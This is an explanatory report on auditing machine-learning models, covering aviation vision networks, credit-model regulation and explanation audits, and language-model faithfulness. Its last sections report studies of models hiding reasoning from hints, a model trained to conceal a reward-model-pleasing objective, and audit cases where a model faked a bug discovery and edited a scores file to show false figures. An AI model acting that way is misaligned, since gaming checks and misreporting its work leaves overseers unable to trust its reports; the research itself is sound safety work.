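| Tests | Compare the network with the table at its stored points, but can miss faults between them | Sample the stated conditions, but miss conditions that nobody photographed |
| Formal proof | Covers every input in a stated range | Can show that small changes to a given picture hardly affect the output |
| Explanation | Can suggest further properties to prove | Can show whether the network uses runway markings or the style of the pictures |

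*LARD 2.0* cites a study that applied formal verification to networks that locate landmarks on a runway. Such guarantees start from a picture already known to show a runway. For example, a proof might establish that brightening each pixel slightly moves the predicted runway corners by less than a pixel, but it would not apply to a picture taken at another airport. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks, a common type for images, but even a faster or more general verifier needs a property to check.

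Explanations could help an auditor of ACAS Xu decide which properties to prove, even though engineers already know what its five inputs mean. A proof covers only a property that someone has thought of. If feature attribution showed that the intruder's speed strongly affected the advice when the intruder was distant and moving away, an engineer could state the expected behavior as a property and check it over the whole input range. Engineers can't do this for a runway camera, so the safety argument has to rely more on explanations and test coverage.

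### What a runway-finding network relies on

Valentin and colleagues examined a network that finds the four corners of a runway in a picture taken during approach. A computer can compare these points with the runway's known dimensions to work out the aircraft's position. The pictures came from the flight simulator X-Plane, Google Earth Studio and two satellite-image services. The researchers wanted to know whether the network relied on the runway or on the look of each source, which could serve as a shortcut.

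The network, a vision transformer, divides each picture into 256 patches and represents every patch by a list z of 384 numbers. The researchers approximated each list as a sum of patterns:

z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂

Each d is a pattern that recurs across the pictures, and x is its strength in this patch. At most eight of the 512 strengths can be nonzero, so a few patterns describe each patch. Sparse autoencoders, like the one Goodfire trained on Evo 2, serve the same purpose, but Valentin and colleagues used an older algorithm.

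They then sorted the patterns by how evenly each one appeared in the four sources, using the standard deviation of its four percentages divided by their mean. This value is about 0.07 for a pattern that appears in 10, 11, 9 and 10 per cent of patches, and about 1.35 for one that appears in 20, 1, 1 and 2 per cent. They called the more even half of the patterns "content" and the other half "style".

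People could judge the result by looking at the patches where each pattern was strongest. In the examples shown, content patterns responded to threshold markings, the edges of the tarmac and the horizon, while style patterns responded to textures and flaws in the simulated graphics. The researchers partly selected these examples, so it is unclear from them how many of the 512 patterns are as easy to recognise.

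To measure reliance, the team multiplied each pattern's average strength by its weight in the network's final step. Content patterns accounted for 82 per cent of the total. This is encouraging, but the paper doesn't report a baseline for comparison. Patterns that are common in all four sources tend to count as content and to have a high average strength, so content might account for more than half the total even if the final weights were random.

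The share also did not show which network was better. The main network was trained on ordinary photographs before it was trained on runways. A second network, trained from scratch, relied on content for 80 per cent of the total, but its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the main network. Even 1.9 pixels is close to the limit, because an error of more than two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

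Valentin and colleagues point out that a feature shared by all four sources, such as clear skies, would count as content even if it had nothing to do with runways. The external tests of COVID-19 detectors had the same weakness. Valentin's team also leaves for later work the more direct test of removing a pattern and measuring how far the predicted corners move.

The study's second result is a monitor for use in flight. It checks which patterns are active and estimates whether the network has found enough of a runway to make its answer usable. Using 34 of the 512 patterns, 78 per cent of which were content patterns, it distinguished pictures with a runway from those without (AUC 0.96). EASA's objectives already include checks on a system's inputs and outputs. The monitor could catch a case that passes both checks, where the picture looks normal and the network gives a precise answer without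 having recognised a runway.

The test was fairly easy, however. The researchers made the pictures without a runway by cropping the original images so that all four corners of the runway lay outside the frame. They did not test the monitor on fog, or on a straight road that looks like a runway from the air. An AUC of 0.96 also means the monitor ranks about one pair in 25 in the wrong order, so an aircraft would need other instruments, or a pilot, to catch its errors.

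## Credit models and the authorities that supervise them

A credit model estimates how likely a borrower is to default. Lenders use the estimate to decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate, and some large banks use it to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. The inputs are mostly columns in a table, such as income, debts and missed payments, so an auditor can say what each one means.

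A credit model's predictions are harder to check, because a loan may take years to go bad and a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The explanations are also harder to trust. In most of the cases above, the researchers produced the explanations themselves, but a refused applicant has to rely on the lender, which may want to keep its model secret and has an interest in defending the refusal.

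### Model risk management

Banks use "model risk" to mean the losses that a faulty or misused model can cause, and "model risk management" to mean the procedures for limiting them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other American bank regulators, divides model validation into three parts. One part, outcomes analysis, compares predictions with what happened. For example, if a model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 3 per cent risk of default, about 30 should have defaulted. Another, ongoing monitoring, checks whether the model still works as customers and markets change.

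The remaining part is to assess whether the model is conceptually sound by examining its design, assumptions and data, and the judgements behind them. Suppose a bank builds a default model using data from ten years of low interest rates and leaves out the share of income that borrowers spend on interest. The model may pass every comparison with past defaults, but a validator who examined the design would ask what happens to these borrowers when rates rise.

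With a traditional scorecard, the validator can read the weights and check whether each makes sense. The American regulators accept that examining a model's theory is not always practical, and suggest "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as alternatives. Explanation methods are therefore one way to judge a model's soundness when nobody can read it.

The regulators also want "effective challenge", which means that the people who criticise a model should have the expertise to find its faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to get them corrected. The regulators warn that even a sound, accurate model can be risky if a bank misuses it, as a hospital would have misused the pneumonia model by using its asthma rule to decide admissions.

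### What supervisors ask for

Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, reviewed model-risk guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. They wrote for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. Only a couple of the guidelines mentioned explainability, but most required it indirectly. Boards must understand models well enough to question them. Developers must document a model's theory, assumptions and logic, and validators who did not build it must judge whether it is sound. A bank would struggle to do any of this with a deep neural network.

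Models bought from another company are harder to check. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied the models. Japan's guidelines allow validators to work from the best information available, but the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates tells firms not to treat a supplier's model as fit for purpose unless they fully understand it.

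Most supervisors also ask banks to examine riskier models more closely, and complex models count as riskier. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out the irony that the demand for explanation is then greatest for the models that are hardest to explain.

They list five weaknesses of the methods that banks could use to meet this demand. The examples in the table are invented.

| Weakness | Example in a credit model |
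|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation blames the applicant's debts, but the model relied mostly on her postcode |
| Instability | Two applicants whose incomes differ by €10 get very different explanations |
| Failure to generalise | An account of the model that fits salaried applicants is wrong for the self-employed |
| No ground truth | Two methods disagree, and no accepted measure shows which is correct |
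| Misleading interpretation | A false explanation sounds sensible, so nobody questions it |

Because of these weaknesses, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors may need to require several explanation methods for each model. Even if the methods agreed, their explanation could still be wrong, and a bank allowed to choose among conflicting results could pick the most convenient one.

The methods also have to serve different audiences. A validator needs an account of the whole model, while a customer may learn more from a counterfactual, for example that the bank would have approved her mortgage if her average debt had been 15 per cent lower.

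### Counterintuitive and more accurate

Under the internal ratings-based approach of the Basel Framework, the international standard for bank capital, a bank can use its own estimates of default risk in its capital calculation if its supervisor agrees. One condition is that the results must be "plausible and intuitive". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that in 2024 the Dutch central bank and the Dutch markets regulator raised the concern that an AI model can give results that are counterintuitive but are better estimates than those of traditional models. Such a model could fail the condition because its results reflected something that bankers did not know.

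Under the condition, a criterion is reasonable if it agrees with expert knowledge, and this can be the right test. Suppose a model predicts that applicants who have defaulted before are less likely to default than other applicants. If the bank has only lent to such applicants when a relative guaranteed the loan, the pattern is real but, like the asthma rule, it depends on the extra precautions taken. A bank that relied on the pattern and stopped asking for guarantors would lose money.

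Suppose a model's predicted risk rises with income above €150,000. This is also counterintuitive, but it may be a sound criterion if most of the bank's high earners live on commissions that disappear in a bad year. A graph of the model's criteria would show both patterns equally clearly, but not which one is sound and which is dangerous.

Accuracy does not distinguish them either, because the bank can measure the model's accuracy only on people it lent to, and all those with an earlier default had a guarantor. The bank would need evidence from outside the model. For instance, it could find out which loans had guarantors, or make a few loans without guarantors and see whether they are repaid. A supervisor could therefore treat a counterintuitive result as a reason to demand that kind of evidence, and reject the model only if the bank has none.

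### Proposals to accept less explanation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let banks trade some explainability for performance. As a start, supervisors could ask developers to justify choosing a complex model by comparing it with a simpler one in various scenarios. Supervisors could go further and allow a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard, provided that it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models. The bank would have to add safeguards, such as frequent tests of the model's stability, closer human oversight, and circuit breakers that halt the model automatically in extreme conditions. For important uses, it would also have to be ready to stop using the model quickly if a flaw appeared.

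These safeguards would catch some faults better than others. A model that uses postcode as a stand-in for race may still pass a stability test, which checks whether a model gives similar answers in similar conditions. Monitoring would reveal rising defaults, but not that the bank had refused applicants who would have repaid, since refused applicants leave no record of repayment.

The trade between accuracy and interpretability may also be unnecessary. Canada's bank supervisor and the Global Risk Institute have argued that complex models are not always more accurate than interpretable ones, which agrees with Rudin's case for interpretable models. The newest models for tabular data outperform interpretable ones more clearly than boosted trees do, so a bank would have a stronger case for an exception to use one of them.

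Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about capital calculations. A supervisor could ban opaque models for this purpose, but banks would then have less reason to develop them for managing risk. As a compromise, the supervisor could allow such models only for some types of loan, or set a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce the capital it must hold.

Under the current Basel III rules, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 per cent of the figure given by the standard method. If the standard figure is €100 billion and the bank's own models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At a minimum capital ratio of 8 per cent, it needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion. A floor of, say, 85 per cent for opaque models would raise this to €6.8 billion. A floor limits the damage from a model that understates risk,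 even if nobody finds out why. But it also removes much of the capital reduction a bank would get from a model that correctly rates its loans as safe.

### The rules in late 2026

On 17 April 2026, American regulators replaced the 2011 guidance, on which much of this practice rested, with the new text. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering, the model risk booklet in the Comptroller's Handbook, and 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

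The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and the regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance covers conventional machine learning, including most credit models, but leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly.

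Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final guideline E-23 in September 2025, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline extends model risk management to AI models throughout the financial institutions the office supervises. The 2023 draft went further than most guidelines by expecting validators to make sure that the people affected by a model's use in the firm could understand the model.

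The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published 12 practices for adopting AI on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the practices are voluntary, and the eighth is for firms to understand how their systems produce results, prefer explainable models where appropriate, and add controls where transparency is limited. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the amount of human oversight should depend partly on how explainable a system is.

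Human oversight does not fully replace explanation, because a loan officer who cannot see why a model refused an applicant has little basis for overruling it. The FSB's consultation draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reported that banks were still cautious about using AI for core financial decisions, partly because of concerns about explainability.

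The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep technical documentation, make the system transparent enough for a lender to interpret its output, and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit scoring, and the later one to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

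### A person's right to an explanation

Applicants in the European Union already have a right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this phrase means in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. She asked how the rating had been reached. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The firm could meet this requirement by telling her to what extent changes in her personal data would have led to a different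 result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

Dun & Bradstreet also argued that it had trade secrets to protect. The court held that a firm that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see.

The right helps a person understand and contest one decision, but a regulator checking a model has to know how it treats everyone. A bank might truthfully tell an applicant that it would have lent to her if she had been in her job for five years. From this, the regulator would still not know whether the model also marks women down, or whether time in a job predicts default at all.

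Even for the applicant, the explanation can show only certain kinds of mistake. If the bank recorded one year in her job and she has worked there for six, the explanation may reveal the error, and correcting it may change the result. If the bank used an illegal criterion, she will find out only if the explanation is complete.

She cannot show from it that the forecast was wrong. Suppose the model put her risk of default at 20 per cent and the bank refuses anyone above 10 per cent. She may be right that she would have repaid. But if 20 of every 100 similar borrowers would default, the forecast was correct for the group, even though the bank also refuses the 80 who would have repaid. To show that 20 per cent was too high, she would need the repayment records of many similar borrowers, which the bank has and she does not.

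### What one counterfactual reveals

A regulator, a journalist or a consumer group might collect explanations from a firm to check its model from outside. How much they can learn depends on the type of model and on whether the firm is honest.

Take a lender that adds up two features of an applicant with weights of 3 and 4, and approves anyone who scores at least 25. An applicant with the values (3, 2) scores

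3 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 17

and is refused, 8 points short. The nearest applicant whom the lender would approve lies in the direction in which the score rises fastest, which is the direction of the weights (3, 4). A step of size t in that direction raises the score by

t × (3² + 4²) = 25t

so the applicant needs t = 8/25 = 0.32. The step is then (0.96, 1.28), and the nearest approved applicant is (3.96, 3.28).

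The lender has not disclosed its weights, but the step reveals their ratio, since 0.96 to 1.28 is 3 to 4. The step would have been zero for any feature the lender ignored. One explanation therefore shows an auditor which features the model uses and their relative weights.

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) proves this for linear models with any number of features. In its setup, an auditor checks whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature, such as a postcode that might stand in for race. The auditor may send the firm details of any made-up applicant, and the firm returns the decision and an explanation.

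Without explanations, the auditor can send pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode and look for a pair that gets different decisions. If 1 per cent of such pairs get different decisions, the auditor needs about 300 random pairs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If the model is linear, the nearest counterfactual for a single applicant is enough to establish with certainty whether decisions depend on postcode.

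Other explanations help less. An anchor describes a group of applicants, including the one in question, who nearly all get the same decision, such as everyone with an income below €30,000 and less than two years in their job. In the worst case, the anchor contains only applicants whose decisions the auditor could already work out, so the number of applicants the auditor must test grows roughly in line with the number of features, about as fast as with no explanations. For a decision tree, the explanation is the path of questions that led to the decision, and the auditor may need to test about as many applicants as the tree has questions and endpoints. In Yadav and colleagues' experiments on standard datasets, typical anchors and paths were considerably more useful than in these worst cases.

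The result for counterfactuals depends on the auditor knowing that the model is linear. In a neural network, the boundary between approval and refusal can bend, so a counterfactual shows the boundary's direction only near one applicant. A feature that has no effect near that applicant may decide the outcome for another.

It also depends on the lender giving the nearest counterfactual. In the example, the lender could instead tell the applicant that it would approve her at (3, 4). This is true, since she would score exactly 25, and it may be more useful advice because she has to change only one feature. But an auditor who took it for the nearest counterfactual would conclude that the first feature had no weight. The auditor could discover the mistake by submitting an application with the values (0, 4), which scores 16 and is refused. If the first feature had no weight, the lender would have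 approved it.

### When nobody can check a made-up explanation

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines what an auditor can do without trusting the firm or knowing what type of model it uses. The auditor receives a random sample of cases, each with the firm's decision and explanation, and has no other access to the model. Refused applicants who compared their letters would be in a similar position.

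They treat a local explanation of case x as having two parts: a region R around x, and a simple rule g that is supposed to match the model f inside that region. The explanation's error is the share of cases in the region for which the rule and the model disagree:

L(x) = P( g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ is in R )

Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it refuses people who earn less than €30,000 and have been in their job for under two years. If 200 other people in an auditor's sample fit this description and the lender refused 190 of them, the explanation's estimated error rate is 5 per cent. But if the explanation lists thirty exact characteristics and the applicant is the only person in the sample who fits them, the auditor has nobody to compare her with. The lender could have invented the explanation, and it would still agree with all the auditor's evidence.

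The auditor's goal is to estimate how many of the firm's explanations have an error above some limit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that this can fail if the sample size n is no larger than

n = c₀ / ( ε λ^(1 − c₁ε) )

Here λ is the share of all cases in the smallest region, ε is the larger of the two margins of error the auditor allows, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. Whatever method the auditor uses, a sample of this size gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some model and set of explanations. When ε is small, the sample has to grow almost in proportion to 1/λ, so halving the smallest region's share of cases roughly doubles the data the auditor needs.

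They also proved that auditing works when the regions are large, but it can still take a lot of data. Suppose every region covers at least 1 per cent of applicants, and the auditor wants to identify explanations that are wrong for more than 10 per cent of their region, with a tolerance of 1 percentage point. Their method then needs about a million cases, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

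With many features, the regions that explanations cover can become extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg showed this with data on three nested spheres, where the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. Because a straight boundary can follow a sphere only over a short distance, any explanation for a point on the outer sphere that uses a straight boundary inside a ball-shaped region either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers no more than 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 10 features, that limit is one case in 19,683, or about 50 in a sample of a million. With 30 features, it is about one in 69 trillion.

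The two papers give such different answers because they start from different assumptions:

| | Yadav and colleagues | Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | The auditor makes them up | A random sample |
| Type of model | Known to be linear or a decision tree | Unknown |
| Firm's explanations | Assumed to be true | May be false |
| What the auditor wants to know | Whether the model uses a feature | Whether the explanations match the model |
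| Main result | One counterfactual can be enough | The data needed can be impossible to collect |

Explanations of credit models are easier to check than those of image networks, because credit tables have fewer features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that auditors can check anchors for tables like these. Explanations with fewer conditions are also easier to check, because they cover more applicants. If the features are independent and each condition fits half of all applicants, an explanation with three conditions covers one applicant in eight, however many other features the table has. With thirty conditions, it covers about one in a billion. A regulator could therefore require a lender to state, in a few conditions, which other applicants each explanation applies to.

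The proof does not cover SHAP, because Shapley values do not define a region or a rule that an auditor could compare with other decisions. This gap in the theory does not show that outsiders can check SHAP explanations. It matters because SHAP was one of the two methods British financial firms reported using most in the 2024 survey.

Passing the audit would not make an explanation trustworthy either, because a rule can match the model's decisions throughout the region it covers and still mislead the applicant. If all the low-income applicants in that region also live in the same district, the lender can attribute its refusals to income when the model used the district.

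### Conflicting interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the value of an explanation depends on whether the giver and the recipient want the same thing. A developer looking for faults in her own model has an incentive to choose the method that reveals the most. But a lender explaining a refusal to someone who may sue has different incentives, and the law often lets the lender choose the method and its settings.

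That choice matters because many explanations can fit the same decision. In the earlier example of a model using income and postcode, postcode contributed 0.30 or 0.10, depending on the order of the inputs, and SHAP would report the average, 0.20. Each figure correctly answers a slightly different question, but a lender worried about a discrimination claim would prefer 0.10. Because explanations have no ground truth, an applicant could not prove that the lender had chosen the wrong one. Researchers have also shown that firms can manipulate common explanation tools to produce the explanations they want.

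The argument is much weaker when an authority can examine the model. A bank supervisor can ask for the model's documentation and validation reports. If it can also run the model, it can produce explanations with its own choice of method, and can change an applicant's postcode to see whether the decision changes. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that only a third party with this kind of additional access can audit explanations. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment opens a similar route for individuals, because an authority or a court can see information that the firm may keep from the customer.

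Access is of little use to supervisors without skilled staff. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that supervisors will have to train staff to assess the explanations banks submit, and that even inherently interpretable models can be hard to understand. When a bank buys its model from a supplier that will not reveal how it works, the supervisor may have no more to examine than the bank does.

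## Large language models

A credit model takes a fixed set of columns as input, so an auditor can at least list everything that might affect its decisions. A large language model accepts any text as input and produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 to the power 100 possible inputs just 20 tokens long.

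People also don't fully know which features of a text should affect an answer. Suppose someone writes "I'm a nurse" before asking how much of a painkiller is safe. That could reasonably make the answer more technical, but it shouldn't change the dose. Sensible people disagree about whether it should make the model more willing to discuss overdoses.

An auditor can ask a language model why it gave an answer. The reply is easy to get and read, but it may not reflect how the model reached the answer. The auditor can instead analyse the model's internal activity while it produces the answer, but this takes much more work and requires access to its internals.

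### A model's account of its own arithmetic

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) compares these two kinds of explanation for how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Inside the network, one path estimated the sum at about 92 while another worked out that the last digit was 5. Together, these results gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

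The researchers also tested whether the last-digit path did what they thought. The same part of the network was active when the model predicted a publication year in a list of journal citations, where the year could be found by adding a volume number ending in 6 to a year ending in 9. When the researchers replaced "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

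The model's own explanation was plausible but not faithful. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without that guidance. The same could happen in other subjects. If a bank asked a language model why it had turned down a loan applicant, the model might give the reasons a loan officer would give, even if its decision rested on something else.

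In that test, the model explained itself only after it had answered. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, in a "chain of thought", so the answer can depend on it. Anthropic's researchers found that this reasoning was faithful for an easy problem and unfaithful for a hard one. The easy problem involved the square root of 0.64, and the network did calculate the square root of 64 on the way. The hard one was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The network divided 4 by 5 and wrote the result, 0.8, as if it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to arrive at the new one, whereas in the easy problem the model kept to the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

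### How often stated reasoning mentions a hint

Tracing a calculation inside a network takes hours, so most researchers measure faithfulness from outside. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint:

disclosure rate = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers)

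Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known measurements in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so long reasoning was not a sign of honesty. Models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

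Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Across 498 questions, the hints changed 10,276 answers. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and did not consistently rise with model size.

The results depended heavily on the method used to judge the reasoning. In one method, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other first searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the cases without a match to a panel of three language models.

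| Hint | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer given in hidden-looking tags | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The grading system expects this answer" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer taken from a database without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

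The professor hint shows why the two judges disagree. Suppose a model writes that a professor favours B, says it will work the problem out for itself, and then argues its way to B. The word search counts this as disclosure, but a reader would think the professor's opinion had made no difference. An auditor needs the model to say what its answer depended on, and mentioning the hint may not do that. Young had no human labels to show which judge was right more often.

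The published figures for DeepSeek-R1 differ for similar reasons. Young found that it acknowledged hints 74.8 per cent of the time, nearly double the 39 per cent reported by Chen and colleagues. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge defined acknowledgement more broadly, and that the model may have changed between the studies. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason. Training a model to reason therefore seems to make it disclose such influences more often, but the rate varies with the conditions.

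A chain of thought that admits to using an improper criterion is useful evidence for an auditor. But when a model often fails to disclose such criteria, a chain of thought that mentions none is only weak evidence that the model didn't use one. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's answers depend on an improper hint, and the model discloses this a quarter of the time. If the chain of thought mentions no hint, the chance that the answer depended on one falls only from 10 per cent to 7.7 per cent. With a disclosure rate of 90 per cent, it would fall to 1.1 per cent.

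Users often see less than the full reasoning. Using a rough word search, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a person who sees only the answer doesn't learn about the hint.

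The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary benchmark questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, giving a different argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and something other than the arguments may have produced the "yes". The paper found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

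Training could make the problem worse, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks innocent may learn to leave out whatever its monitors look for.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The other source of evidence is the network's internal activity. At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of thousands of numbers. A single number usually has no clear meaning, because the network represents many more ideas than the list has numbers, and each idea is spread across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to separate these ideas.

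Researchers first run the language model on a large amount of text and record the list h that one layer produces for each token. They then train the autoencoder to rebuild each h as a sum of a few recurring patterns, as in the study of the runway-finding network:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Here the strengths f are never negative, and M is larger than the number of entries in h, so there are plenty of patterns d to choose from. Training adjusts the patterns and the rule for calculating the strengths to make this sum small:

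‖h − ĥ‖² + λ( f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M )

The first term penalises a poor copy of h. The second penalises using many patterns at once, and λ sets how much that matters.

Suppose h is (1.2, 1.6) and the autoencoder has the three patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild h exactly from the first two, with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, which total 2.8. It could also rebuild h exactly from the third, with a strength of 2, so the penalty favours using the third pattern alone. If that pattern recurs in passages about the same subject, it may correspond to an idea that the model uses.

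Researchers call these patterns features. To name one, a person or another language model reads the passages where the feature is strongest and looks for what they have in common. The name is a guess and can fit badly, as it did for the prophage feature in the DNA model Evo 2.

To test the guess, researchers change the feature while the language model is running. To move feature i from strength fᵢ to strength a, they replace h with

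h′ = h + (a − fᵢ) dᵢ

and let the model continue from there. In one experiment, Anthropic asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Replacing the internal features for Texas with those for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. That experiment used a method related to sparse autoencoders, but the logic is the same. It is also the logic of swapping the marker on an X-ray, except that the edit takes place inside the network and can change an idea that has no single location in the text.

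A test like this can show that a feature affects the output, but a feature may matter even if changing it alone has no effect, as with two copies of a DNA motif. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that its tracing method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that people needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

### Four teams look for a hidden objective

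In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find a bad criterion that a model had been trained to conceal. The criterion concerned flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give better ones. A language model may learn to exploit these flaws instead of being helpful.

The researchers trained a version of Claude on invented documents describing such flaws. According to the documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit some of the flaws and penalised it for mentioning them. It then exploited other flaws it had read about but never been rewarded for exploiting, such as a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. It had therefore learned a general aim of pleasing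 reward models, not just a list of habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not identify the objective. Asking the model directly was of limited use because, as Anthropic notes, it tended not to reveal its objective.

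The teams knew that there was something to find. An auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is, and may stop too early or mistake a harmless quirk for a hidden aim. No team received a sound model, so the exercise could not show how often they would have raised a false alarm.

The experiment also can't show how much the internal analysis contributed. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, while the unsuccessful one had neither. The invented documents described the flaws, so a team that searched the data could find the objective without looking inside the network. A real model might acquire a bad objective from millions of small rewards, with no document that describes it. A fairer test of internal analysis would give one team the weights but not the data, and include some models with no hidden objective.

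Anthropic's researchers later found more direct evidence that the internal features affected the model's behaviour. Using the same method as in the addition study, they found a feature for reward-model flaws that was active in all 100 ordinary conversations, but in only one of 100 when they removed the conversation format. When they suppressed this and related features, the probability that the model would add a verse about its own poem fell from about 48 per cent to 12 per cent. They knew about the objective before they began, so they confirmed it rather than discovered it.

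### Internal analysis of models released in 2026

AI companies publish system cards, which report the tests they ran before releasing a model. Anthropic's tests include an alignment audit, which looks for signs that the model deceives people or pursues aims of its own. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) applied a new way of reading a model's internal activity to cases from several of these audits, including the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

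Their method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It translates a layer's activity into a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model say, either immediately or later on. The researchers first calculate

J = E[ ∂h_final / ∂h ]

h is the activity at the layer being read, and h_final is the activity at the last layer, from which the model produces its next token. The derivative measures how far a small change in h changes h_final. E averages this derivative over many positions in a thousand sample texts, which removes effects peculiar to one text. Multiplying a particular h by J and then applying the model's usual step for turning final activity into words gives the list. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the lens needs no training, and nobody has to name its results.

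The cases in the Opus 4.6 audit involved conduct that most people could judge. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some software, decided to add one, and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan and "fake" as it wrote that it would add the bug, before its own text contained any such word. In another, the model had to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false figures.

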